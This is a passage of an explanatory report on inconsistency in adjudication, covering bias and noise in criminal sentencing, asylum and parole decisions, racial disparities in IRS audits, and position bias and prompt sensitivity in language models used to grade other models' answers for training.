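# Inconsistent judging in courts and in AI models that grade other models

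## What does it mean for a judge or a grader to be inconsistent?

Courts and tax authorities decide large numbers of similar cases and divide the work among many officials. Two officials with the same file and the same rules often reach different results, and one official may reach a different result on another day. The legal scholar Fischman notes in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that studies of such disparities among criminal courts go back at least to 1919. In the 2020s, people began to make the same complaint about large language models. Developers now use these models to grade the answers of other language models, and they use many of the grades to train new models. The grades can change with the order of the answers or the wording of the instructions, and they can change on a second run even when the input is the same.

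In this report, an "adjudicator" is any person or system that decides cases under a standard. "Judge" always means a human. A language model that scores or compares answers is a "model grader", although most of the technical literature uses the term "LLM-as-a-judge".

### Bias and noise

The usual terms for describing inconsistent judging come from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). A decision's error is how far it falls above or below the right decision. Bias is the average of those errors, and noise is unwanted scatter among decisions that ought to be the same. In an example from Vasant Dhar's review of the book in the Los Angeles Review of Books, two felons who both deserve five years receive three and seven. The errors are minus two and plus two years, so the bias is zero even though both sentences are wrong.

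Because plus and minus errors cancel in an average, statisticians square each error before averaging. The result, the mean squared error, splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Noise here is the standard deviation of the errors, so noise² is their variance. Bias² and noise² count equally in this measure of error, so a month of noise adds as much to it as a month of bias.

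Not all variation in judgment is unwanted. Nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, for example, and Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the concept of noise applies mainly where an organisation means to speak with one voice. Even in a court, the law may allow more than one outcome. Fischman calls the share of such cases "indeterminacy" and distinguishes it from error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) raises the same problem for the human ratings that developers use to check model graders, because some of the variation between raters is meaningful.

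Whether a fault counts as bias or noise also depends on whose decisions are averaged. In the looser everyday sense, people can fairly call a lenient judge biased, because that judge's own errors run in one direction. Across the whole court, though, one lenient judge among severe ones adds scatter, which counts as noise.

### Level, pattern and occasion

Noise has parts of its own. An invented example shows them. Three judges sentence the same three offenders, in months.

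| | Offender 1 | Offender 2 | Offender 3 | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Judge B | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| Judge C | 15 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| Offender's average | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

Level noise is the difference between adjudicators in average severity. Their averages are in the right-hand column. A's is 6 months below the overall average of 24 months, B's is equal to it, and C's is 6 months above it. The squares of these differences are 36, 0 and 36, and their mean, the level variance, is 24.

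If the judges differed only in average severity, A would always sentence 6 months below an offender's average, giving the first offender 6 months and the third 30. A gives them 9 and 27, which is 3 months more and 3 months less. C departs by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and B does not depart at all. These departures are pattern noise, which is the difference between adjudicators in which cases they treat severely, beyond their average severity. Squaring the four departures of 3 months gives a total of 36, and dividing by the nine sentences gives a pattern variance of 4.

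The total can be checked directly. The variance of the three sentences is 6 for the first offender, 24 for the second and 54 for the third. The mean of these variances is 28, which equals 24 plus 4. The noise is the square root of 28, about 5.3 months.

The split depends on the unit. In percentages, A is always 25% below B and C is always 25% above B, so all the noise in this table would be level noise. Two studies of the same court could report different splits simply because they used different units.

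Suppose the right sentences were 10, 22 and 34 months. The judges' average sentence is then 2 months too long in each case, so bias² is 4 and the mean squared error is 32. Removing the bias would reduce the error to 28, while halving the noise would reduce it to 11.

Occasion noise is the difference between decisions of the same adjudicator on the same case at different times. Suppose each judge decides every case twice, and the two sentences fall 3 months either side of the figure in the table: C gives the third offender 42 months in March and 48 in June. That adds an occasion variance of 9, and the full identity reads:

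noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion² = 24 + 4 + 9 = 37

The noise is now about 6.1 months. If C had decided the third case only in June, the record would show 48 months, and the extra 3 months would look like a stable tendency to be severe towards that kind of offender. With only one decision per judge and case, nobody can tell a stable tendency from the effect of the occasion. For this reason, some accounts, such as *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), give only level² + pattern² and count occasion noise as part of pattern noise. The three-part sum uses the same arithmetic but limits "pattern" to what stays stable from one occasion to the next.

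Most of the noise in the invented table is level noise, but Dhar reports the book's view that pattern noise is usually larger in practice. Pattern noise is also awkward to deal with, because finding the adjudicator with the right average doesn't remove it. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) applies the three terms to disagreement among four language models. No single model was the most cautious throughout, which the paper attributes to pattern noise.

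Not everyone accepts that the parts can be traced neatly to individuals. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulated people taking advice from colleagues or algorithms. They found that scatter across the population came from occasion noise in the environment, not from noise in the human advice. The identity still holds, as it does for any table of numbers, but their result bears on whether each term has its cause in one person.

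### Three ways of measuring noise

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to give the same case to many adjudicators who cannot confer. Kahneman and his co-authors call this a noise audit. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm that asked all its analysts to value a company from the same accounts; any two valuations differed by 44% on average. An audit doesn't require correct answers, and the figure of 28 above was calculated before the example included any correct sentences. Because an audit doesn't compare decisions with correct answers, it cannot detect bias. If each person decides each case only once, the pattern term also includes occasion noise, and the audit cannot separate the two.

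The method is also artificial. It uses written summaries of crimes, with no defendant in the room, and nobody goes to prison as a result. Dhar expects audits to work less well in justice than in insurance, because it is harder to tell whether two crimes are the same than whether two insurance applications are.

Real cases avoid the artificiality, but normally only one judge decides each case. Researchers get around this by studying courts that assign cases at random. With enough cases, every judge's caseload is about equally serious, so a gap between two judges' average sentences comes from the judges. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith define disparity as differences in average prison sentence for comparable caseloads.

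Averages capture level noise and little else. In the table, they would recover the level variance of 24 and miss only the pattern variance of 4, but Fischman shows that the loss can be much larger. Two judges who each find for the plaintiff in half their cases have the same average whether they agree on every case, disagree on every case, or both toss coins. When cases are randomly assigned, the averages do set a range for how often two judges would disagree. If one judge decides a share *p* of cases in a given direction and the other a share *q*, they must disagree in at least |*p* − *q*| of the cases and can disagree in at most *p* + *q* or 2 − *p* − *q*, whichever is smaller. Fischman gives the example of two US Supreme Court justices in the 2000–2009 terms, Clarence Thomas, who voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who did so 62% of the time. Based on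 those figures alone, their rate of disagreement could be anything from 33% to 91%.

Extra information can narrow the range of possible disagreement rates. Canadian refugee appeals pass through more than one stage of decision, and *Judicial Errors* uses this to estimate that judges disagree on at least 17% of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods. Published gaps between judges' averages are therefore best read as lower limits on how often the outcome depended on the judge.

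Neither method measures occasion noise separately, and Fischman's basic model leaves it out for simplicity by assuming that a judge would always decide a given case the same way. Measuring it requires giving the same adjudicator the same case more than once, which is hard because people remember cases. Dhar graded 120 student projects twice, trusting that with so many he would have forgotten his first marks. Repeating cases with one adjudicator also doesn't show how that adjudicator compares with others.

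Repeating a test is easy with a model grader, because the model keeps no memory of the earlier run unless someone supplies it. But a plain repeat is a weak test. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a software tool for auditing graders, therefore compares two flip rates, one for plain repeats and one for edits that preserve the meaning. A flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed. One small grader, Gemma 3 4B, changed its choice between two answers in only 0.3–0.4% of plain repeats, but in 13.8–16.0% of cases after meaning-preserving edits. When the edit rewords the grader's instructions, the resulting changes in verdict are called prompt sensitivity.

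A grader may also favour an answer because of where it appears in the order, which is called position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a grader that always picked the first answer would score perfectly on a repeat test. This tendency biases every comparison in the same direction if a developer always shows the new model's answer first, but it acts as noise, scattering the verdicts, if the order is random.

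### Agreement beyond chance

Many studies report how often two raters agree, and the raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two graders each mark 100 answers as pass or fail. Both pass 70 of the same answers, both fail another 10, and they split on the remaining 20. They agree on 80%. But each passes 80 of the 100, so two graders handing out passes at that rate with no regard to content would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

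κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If each grader had passed half the answers instead, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. So kappas from two sets of cases are hard to compare when the mix of verdicts differs.

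*Not Self-Decidable* gives an example from outside AI, the field trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5. Six diagnoses had agreement scores between 0.20 and 0.39, and three scored below 0.20, after decades of effort to turn the criteria into explicit rules.

Kappa measures agreement between two raters, so it measures correctness only if one of them is known to be right. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges make the same wrong decision in every case, which would give them a kappa of 1. If a third judge who decides every case correctly joins, the court becomes less consistent but more accurate.

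### How a model grader works

A developer sends a language model an instruction, the question and one or more answers, and ordinary software extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Hassell and colleagues distinguish graders that return pass or fail, graders that score one answer on a scale, such as 1 to 10, and graders that choose the better of two answers. Sibony holds that relative judgements are less noisy than absolute ones, since two people may mean different things by "outstanding" and still agree on who is better. This favours pairwise choice, although the order in which the two answers appear could affect the verdict.

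A rubric breaks the verdict into smaller ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten specific claims, giving a yes or no for each. It got 4.72% of these verdicts wrong, and the errors were almost purely bias because nearly all went in the same direction. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from the answer (false positives) and rejected 0.1% of those present (false negatives).

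Zhu could say so because the correct verdicts were known. Without them, a single run of a single grader shows little about that grader. Zhu computed a standard reliability coefficient, a measure of how consistently the items of a test rank those who take it, and got 0.5223 from the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones. The two values were nearly equal because the coefficient described the collection of answers, not the grader. Assessing the grader requires correct labels or some variation in the grader itself, such as a second phrasing of its instructions.

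Language models can be noisy, even though Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms eliminate noise and Sunstein (2022) promised "No Noise" in the subtitle of *Governing by Algorithm*. Those claims are true of a formula that adds up points, but a language model usually draws each word of its reply from a set of probabilities, so two runs can give different replies. Developers can turn most of this randomness off, as Norman and colleagues did, and still find graders that favor one position.

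### From grades to rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A checker or grader gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. A checker can compare an arithmetic answer with a key or run code against tests. Summaries, advice and legal arguments can't be checked in these ways, and a training run needs far more grades than people can supply in time. A model can grade them instead, giving each answer a score, the share of rubric items it meets, or the share of pairwise comparisons it wins.

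A reward of 7 means little until one knows what else the policy might have written. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, therefore has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, m the average reward of the group and s the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to its size, with a limit on how far one step can go. Suppose four answers score 9, 7, 6 and 6. The average is 7 and the standard deviation about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. If all four had scored the same, the question would have taught the policy nothing.

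An error on one answer also affects the others. If the grader wrongly gives the third answer 9 instead of 6, the average rises to 7.75 and the second answer's advantage falls from 0 to −0.58. Training then makes the second answer less likely, although its own grade was correct.

Other disagreements disappear because the formula removes differences in average and in spread. If the three sentences from each of judges A, B and C are treated as rewards for three answers to one question, each judge's figures become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and the 5.3 months of noise between the judges is removed. This works only if one grader, under one set of instructions, scores the whole group. If a mild grader and a severe one divide the answers between them, level noise returns, and the answers the mild grader scores gain an advantage they did not earn.

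## How much does a court outcome depend on which judge hears the case, and when?

In the spring of 1974, fifty federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont sentenced the same defendants on paper, in what would now be called a noise audit. A committee of judges and lawyers from the Second Circuit, the federal court region made up of those three states, organised the exercise to see how much the judges disagreed. Partridge and Eldridge (1974) reported the results in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*.

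Each week for six weeks, each judge received five presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender's record and background. The first twenty reports came from real cases in the region, with names and dates altered, and the organisers looked for cases that judges would not find unusual. The other ten each came in two versions that differed in a single feature. No judge received a report on a defendant he or she had actually sentenced. The judges returned 1,442 responses, about as many sentences as they normally passed in half a year.

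### Fifty judges, one file

Five of the first twenty cases give an idea of the spread. The terms are prison terms unless the table gives something else.

| Type of case | Most severe | Middle of the list | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years and $65,000 | 10 years and $50,000 | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years and $5,000 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Income tax | 3 years and $5,000 | 1 year and $5,000 | 3 months and $5,000 |
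| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months, then 21 months' unsupervised probation | suspended if the offender left the country |
| Stolen securities | 3 years | 3 years' probation | 1 year's probation |

A few eccentric judges cannot explain these gaps. In the extortion case, twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave 8 years or less. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only four of the twenty cases, and in all four they chose prison. Even without the five most severe and five least severe sentences in each case, the judges were still divided over prison in twelve cases.

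Parole would have narrowed the gaps in time served. In the extortion case, the minimum time before parole ranged from one year to six years and eight months. But parole could not affect the choice between prison and probation.

Partridge and Eldridge took seriously the objection that the judges were only doing an exercise. The judges never saw the defendants, but Partridge and Eldridge thought this mattered little for the spread. A defendant who makes a good impression probably gets a lower sentence from every judge, and it would be odd if meeting him made the severe judges lenient and the lenient ones severe. They worried more that the sentences had no real effect, so the judges may have taken less care than usual. A few of the sentences were in fact unlawful. To check, they picked eight cases of kinds that nearly every judge saw regularly, and counted only judges with at least five years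 on the bench. The spread was much the same. That is reassuring, although an experienced judge can also be careless when nobody is going to prison. Giving all the judges the same report probably made the spread smaller than it would be in practice, where two probation officers may describe similar offenders differently.

The experiment also tested some obvious explanations for the disagreement. Sentences varied widely within districts and much less between them. Experienced judges disagreed about as much as newer ones. In two of the ten paired cases, only half the judges saw a probation officer's sentence recommendation, and it had no statistically significant effect. Two other pairs varied whether the defendant was addicted to heroin, which had no discernible effect on the spread of sentences. These null results are weak evidence because there were so few judges. The statistical test generally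 needed a gap of about 40 percentage points between two groups to detect a difference, so it would have missed a moderate effect. Judges may also have given less weight to recommendations from a fictitious officer than they would have given to those from an officer they knew.

### Hanging judges are rare

The popular explanation for unequal sentences is that some judges are harsh and others lenient, which would be level noise. Partridge and Eldridge tested this by ranking all fifty judges in each of thirteen cases, from 1 for the most severe to 50 for the least. A judge in the middle of every ranking would average 25.5.

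Twenty-nine of the fifty judges had averages within three points of that figure, but twenty-six of them were among the ten most severe judges in at least one case and among the ten least severe in another. One judge, with an average of 27.0, passed the second most severe sentence in one case and the least severe in another. Only two judges were consistently severe, and only one was consistently lenient.

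The variance of the fifty judges' published average ranks is about 36, compared with roughly 200 for the individual ranks. By this rough calculation, level noise accounts for less than a fifth of the scatter, and some of that is due to chance, since each average covers only thirteen cases. The rest is pattern noise plus an unknown amount of occasion noise, which can't be separated because each judge saw each case only once.

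Five years later, interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) analysed the answers of 208 of them in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Each case was a card listing seven facts. The crime was bank robbery or fraud, and the sum was under $1,000 or over $100,000. The offender was young or old, had either no record or twelve arrests and four convictions, had led the crime or followed others, and had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. The last fact was whether a robber had used a weapon or a fraudster belonged to a criminal organisation. The judges said how much time each offender should actually serve.

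Because every judge sentenced every card, Clancy and colleagues could divide the variation in prison terms by its source. Differences between the cases accounted for 45%, and differences between the judges' average severity, which is level noise, accounted for 21%. Interactions between judge and case made up the remaining 34%. They traced 22.8 points of this to pattern noise, which arises when judges give different weight to the same fact. Half of the pattern noise came from the type of crime, because some judges thought bank robbery much worse than fraud and others saw less difference. The offender's record came next, at 4.8 points. The leftover 11 points are harder to assign and would include anything that changed from one moment to the next.

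The average sentence was seven years. The paper's sums of squares imply about 2.7 years of level noise and about 2.8 years of identified pattern noise. Combined by adding their squares, as in the previous section, these come to just under four years. The judge mattered even more for the other parts of a sentence, where the facts on the card explained 1% of the variation in supervised time and 4% in fines.

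These percentages apply to the sixteen cards, not to American courts in general. The cards used only extreme values, such as a clean record or a very long one, so the cases differed more than ordinary cases do, which raises the share that the case explains. But the cards gave only seven facts, and judges may have imagined the rest differently, which would inflate the share due to judges. Clancy and colleagues treated the figures as indicators of disagreement, not as precise measures of it.

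Level noise was minor in the 1974 study but nearly as large as the identified pattern noise in the later survey. The unit of measurement may explain part of the difference. Ranks give a disagreement over two months' probation as much weight as one over ten years in prison, while a calculation in years gives most of the weight to long sentences. The survey also covered the whole country, and its Southern judges gave substantially heavier sentences than the others, which adds to the differences between judges' averages. In both studies, pattern noise is too large to ignore.

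### Judges in the same courthouse

Studies of real cases compare the whole caseloads of judges in the same courthouse, where judges receive cases more or less at random. The largest recent study, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), covers 413 judges and 143,589 cases in 30 cities between 2005 and 2017.

The Commission writes the federal sentencing guidelines, which give a range of months for each combination of offence and criminal record. Judges have to consult the range, but since a 2005 Supreme Court decision they don't have to follow it. The Commission compared each sentence with the bottom of the range, called the guideline minimum. If the minimum is 63 months and the judge gives 39, the sentence is 38.1% below the minimum. The Commission averaged these percentages over all of a judge's cases and subtracted the average for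 the city. Chicago's judges, for example, sentenced 28.1% below the minimum on average from 2011 to 2017. The most severe of the 24 judges there was 32.4 percentage points above the city's average, and the most lenient was 17.0 points below it.

In that period, the gap between the two extreme judges was widest in Philadelphia, at 63.8 points, and narrowest in Oklahoma City, at 6.9. The average over the 30 cities was 27.6 points, up from 18.2 in the years just after the 2005 decision. In a case with a guideline minimum of 60 months, about the national average, a gap of 27.6 points amounts to almost 17 months. The gap in such a case would be 38 months in Philadelphia and 4 months in Oklahoma City.

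The Commission warned readers not to use its figures to rank cities. One problem with such a ranking is that the gap between the two most extreme judges tends to grow with the number of judges, because a larger bench is more likely to include an unusual one. Manhattan, with 38 judges, had a gap of 59.1 points, and Houston, with 11, had a gap of 38.4. But the standard deviation, which takes every judge into account, was higher in Houston (14.6 points) than in Manhattan (12.9).

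Chance differences in the cases judges receive add to all these gaps. The Commission included only judges who had imposed at least 50 sentences in a period. If a judge's individual sentences vary by, say, 30 points around their average, an average over 50 of them will typically be off by about 4 points. That error is small compared with the gap in Philadelphia but large compared with the one in Oklahoma City, where the judges may have been even closer than they appear.

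TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, made a simpler comparison. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges in 159 courthouses, who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. TRAC compared the judges' median prison sentences within each courthouse. In seven courthouses, all the judges had the same median. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart, and in five they were more than 60 months apart. Philadelphia again had the widest gap among the large cities, with medians from 0 to 64 months. A median of 0 means that at least half of that judge's defendants received no prison time. Miami had the narrowest gap of the twelve large courthouses, from 21 to 37 months.

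TRAC's measure is easy to understand, but a judge who happens to draw more drug or firearms cases will have longer sentences for that reason alone. The Commission's percentages largely remove this problem, since the guideline minimum rises with the seriousness of the case. But the judge helps set that minimum by finding facts, such as the amount lost in a fraud, so two judges could give the same offender different sentences and still be the same distance from the minimum each had calculated.

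### What random assignment can and cannot do

Random assignment balances judges' caseloads by seriousness and by features that nobody recorded, such as how sympathetic the defendants are. It also spreads prosecutors evenly among the judges, as long as prosecutors cannot steer cases towards a particular judge. If outcomes still differ between judges by more than chance can explain, the difference has to come from the judges or from something that happens because people know which judge has the case.

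Some prosecutors may add charges that carry a mandatory minimum sentence once they learn that a lenient judge has the case. The Commission therefore excluded cases in which a mandatory minimum equalled or exceeded the guideline minimum. It also excluded cases in which the defendant received a reduction for helping the government, and several other kinds, which left 49.2% of all cases in the 30 cities. Its results describe cases in which judges had room to choose the sentence. Defence lawyers can also respond to the judge, for instance by advising a client to plead guilty.

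Assignment is not always random, either. TRAC notes that semi-retired judges may take on specialised work, and that researchers have written surprisingly little about how courts allocate cases in practice. The method also works only within a single courthouse, since two judges in different cities may differ because their cities have different crimes.

Even with perfect random assignment, comparing judges' averages misses most pattern noise, which was slightly larger than level noise in the 1981 survey. Judges in a courthouse like Oklahoma City's, where the averages are nearly the same, could still disagree about many individual defendants.

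### Asylum

Asylum cases show larger gaps than sentencing does. An immigration judge mainly decides whether an applicant may stay in the country or must face removal. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined about 140,000 decisions by US immigration judges, along with decisions by asylum officers and appeal bodies. It compared judges in the same court who heard applicants from the same country, which removes much of the variation in the strength of claims. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%.

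If these two judges had similar caseloads, the method in the previous section implies that they would have reached different results in at least 83% and at most 93% of cases. The averages alone therefore nearly determine how often this pair would disagree, which they could not do for the two Supreme Court justices. This pair is extreme, and most colleagues' averages were much closer together. Nationality is also a coarse control, since two Colombians can have very different claims, and one may have a lawyer while the other has none. Neither point comes close to explaining an 83-point gap between judges with comparable caseloads.

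There is solid evidence that outcomes depend on the judge. Experiments with identical files and comparisons of real caseloads both show this, and the two methods have different weaknesses. The size of the effect in an ordinary case is less certain.

### Breaks, streaks and dice

None of this shows whether a judge would decide the same case differently on another day. Partridge and Eldridge left a judge's moods out of their definition of disparity. Clancy and colleagues did not measure changes over time, so they expected their figures to understate the total disparity. Researchers have studied the question without repeating cases, by looking for an irrelevant factor that changes from one decision to the next and checking whether outcomes change with it.

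The best-known example is a study of Israeli parole hearings by Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges, whose day was split into three sessions by two food breaks. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session. That share fell towards zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that making many decisions in a row tires judges, who then fall back on the easy option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

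The main difficulty is that the cases were not heard in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) learned this by asking people involved in the hearings how the day was arranged. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in each group. These prisoners win less often, so the success rate would fall through the session even if the judges never tired. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

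Glöckner (2016) raised another possibility in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*. Rulings in a prisoner's favour took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly quick refusals then. Glöckner simulated judges who managed their time this way and found that a good part of the drop could appear without hunger or fatigue. The size of the drop also counts against the original explanation. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2017 that if hunger affected the mind so strongly, people would notice it everywhere, and nobody would schedule surgery or teaching before lunch.

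The meal-break effect should be considered disputed. The pattern in the rulings is real, and fatigue may contribute to it, but the study can't separate the effect of fatigue from that of scheduling. Doing so would require a court to randomize both the order of cases and the times of breaks.

There is better evidence for a smaller effect, that of a judge's last decision on the next one. *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. An asylum judge who had just granted one application was up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant the next. The tendency was stronger after two similar decisions in a row, and weaker among experienced judges. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue attribute it to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of the same result is "due" to end. On this account, a judge who has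 granted two claims in a row begins to suspect that the third is weak.

This study is less open to the objection about case order. If similar cases tended to arrive together, a grant would make another grant more likely, which is the opposite of the finding. In the study's analysis, quotas and a wish to appear even-handed both fitted the data less well. The analysis could not fully exclude a contrast effect, in which a decent claim looks poor because it follows an excellent one. The difference hardly matters for measuring noise, since either way the applicant's result depends on someone else's case. The evidence that the effect exists is fairly solid. The effect is modest, at 3.3 percentage points, while the choice of judge could move an applicant's chances by tens of points.

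Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number carries no information. In *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a shoplifter's case file and had them roll a pair of dice to determine the sentence the prosecutor was supposedly demanding. The dice were loaded and always totaled 3 or 9. Participants who rolled 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled 9 gave 7.8. If each total were equally likely, the dice would add about 1.3 months of noise to an average sentence of about 6.5 months.

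The dice result is weak evidence about courts because it rests on one experiment with about fifty participants, an invented case and no consequences. The broader claim that numbers influence judges has more support. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, asked 167 US federal magistrate judges to set damages for a badly injured man. Some of them first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that the damages could not exceed $75,000, the threshold for bringing the case in a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among the judges who saw no such motion. This study tested the same idea on sitting judges but did not repeat the dice experiment. Judges also encounter anchors in real cases, such as a prosecutor's demand or a plaintiff's claim, but those numbers usually carry some information, so a judge who gives them some weight isn't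 necessarily making a mistake.

### Is the variation unwanted?

Many judges would accept most of these measurements but deny that they reveal a fault. They would argue that sentencing requires judgment about a whole person, and that a system that trusts people to judge must expect them to differ. Despite its own figures, TRAC holds that differences between judges are not in themselves unwarranted disparity, and that no set of rules can replace an individual decision. Partridge and Eldridge thought that each of their fifty judges might be able to give a rational and consistent account of his or her sentences, though no single account would fit all of them.

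The 1981 survey gives some support to this reading. The judges named the main purpose of the sentence in four of the sixteen cases, and a majority named the same purpose in only three of the sixteen. Judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets tended to give longer terms than those who hoped for rehabilitation. Since the judges stated their purposes after sentencing, some may have been explaining a sentence they had already chosen. Still, much of the disagreement depended on particular facts, such as the type of crime, as it would if judges held stable views about what makes an offence serious.

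But the need to tailor sentences to individual offenders does not explain the differences in the identical-case experiments, because the judges given each file were all sentencing the same offender. The differences reflected the judges' own views of punishment. Clancy and colleagues described the judges as already following their own guidelines, which differed from judge to judge. Even this is defensible if the law deliberately leaves the purpose of punishment to the judge. In that case, a defendant who receives fifteen years when another judge would have given five is unlucky but not wronged. Whether a legal system should accept this depends on what the law is for, which measuring noise cannot settle.

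But the defence covers only differences that come from a considered view of the case. Nobody offers it for a decision that depends on the previous applicant's claim or a roll of the dice. The two kinds are hard to tell apart in court records, because a sentence that seems to reflect a judge's philosophy may depend partly on the time of day.

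## Are tax audits inconsistent, or consistently unequal?

Courts decide cases that other people bring to them, whereas a tax authority also chooses its cases. Two taxpayers in the same position may therefore be treated differently when the authority picks returns to audit, when an examiner works out what each of them owes, or if an appeals officer or a court reviews the result. The evidence on how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks returns is unusually detailed.

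### Audit rates by race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. They studied 148 million individual returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000, or one in 190. Tax returns don't record race, so they used each filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the filer was Black.

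The method multiplies odds, which start at 12 to 88 because about 12% of Americans are Black. Suppose that a filer's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, that the surname is three times as common, and that Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the filer's neighbourhood. Multiplying the starting odds by 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 gives about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% probability that the filer is Black. This assumes that the three clues are unrelated within each group. Elzayn and colleagues accept that this is probably false, but they got similar results using the neighbourhood alone.

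They then used these probabilities to estimate audit rates in two ways. The first method counts the filer above as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black taxpayer. It gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. This gap of 0.81 percentage points is probably too small, because counting people partly in the wrong group pulls the two averages together. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and compares its values at probabilities of 0 and 1. This gives a gap of 1.34 points, which is probably too large, because names and neighbourhoods are also related to income, which affects audits.

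The researchers checked both expectations against about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, where most voters state their race. The errors were in the expected directions, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Four other tax years between 2010 and 2018 gave similar results.

### The part played by one tax credit

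Much of the gap involves the earned income tax credit (EITC), which supports workers with low and middle incomes. It is refundable, so the government pays out any part that exceeds the tax due. The IRS audited about 1.45% of people who claimed it and 0.31% of those who did not.

In the main breakdown by Elzayn and colleagues, Black taxpayers' higher rate of claiming the credit accounts for only about a fifth of the overall audit gap. Another 70% to 73% comes from unequal audit rates among people who claim it. On the lower of the two estimates, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Other methods of splitting the gap attribute anywhere from 32% to 83% of it to this difference among claimants.

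Prejudice among examiners is unlikely to explain the disparity. A program called the Dependent Database selected about three-quarters of the audited EITC returns, using fixed rules and risk scores. It did not use race as an input, and no official reviewed its choices.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers needed to know about errors on returns that the IRS had not chosen to audit. They used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 for which the IRS had picked returns at random and checked them almost line by line. They ranked the EITC claimants' returns in this set by different objectives and simulated auditing the top 1.45% of each ranking. Some rankings used the true errors, which no tax authority could know in advance, and others used predictions from a statistical model trained on information much like the IRS's own.

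| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest credit overclaims, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest credit overclaims, known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total unpaid tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total unpaid tax, known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when audits target the largest amounts of unpaid tax instead of the largest credit overclaims. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come mainly from people who understate their business income so heavily that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants' returns had this error, compared with 16% of other claimants' returns. The eligibility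 rules may contribute to this difference, since an adult who helps to support an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

The objective explains only part of the gap. If the IRS had known credit overclaims exactly, the gap would have been 1.08 points, but it was actually 1.96. Prediction errors may account for part of the difference. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check a child's parentage lack the father's details more often when the taxpayer is Black.

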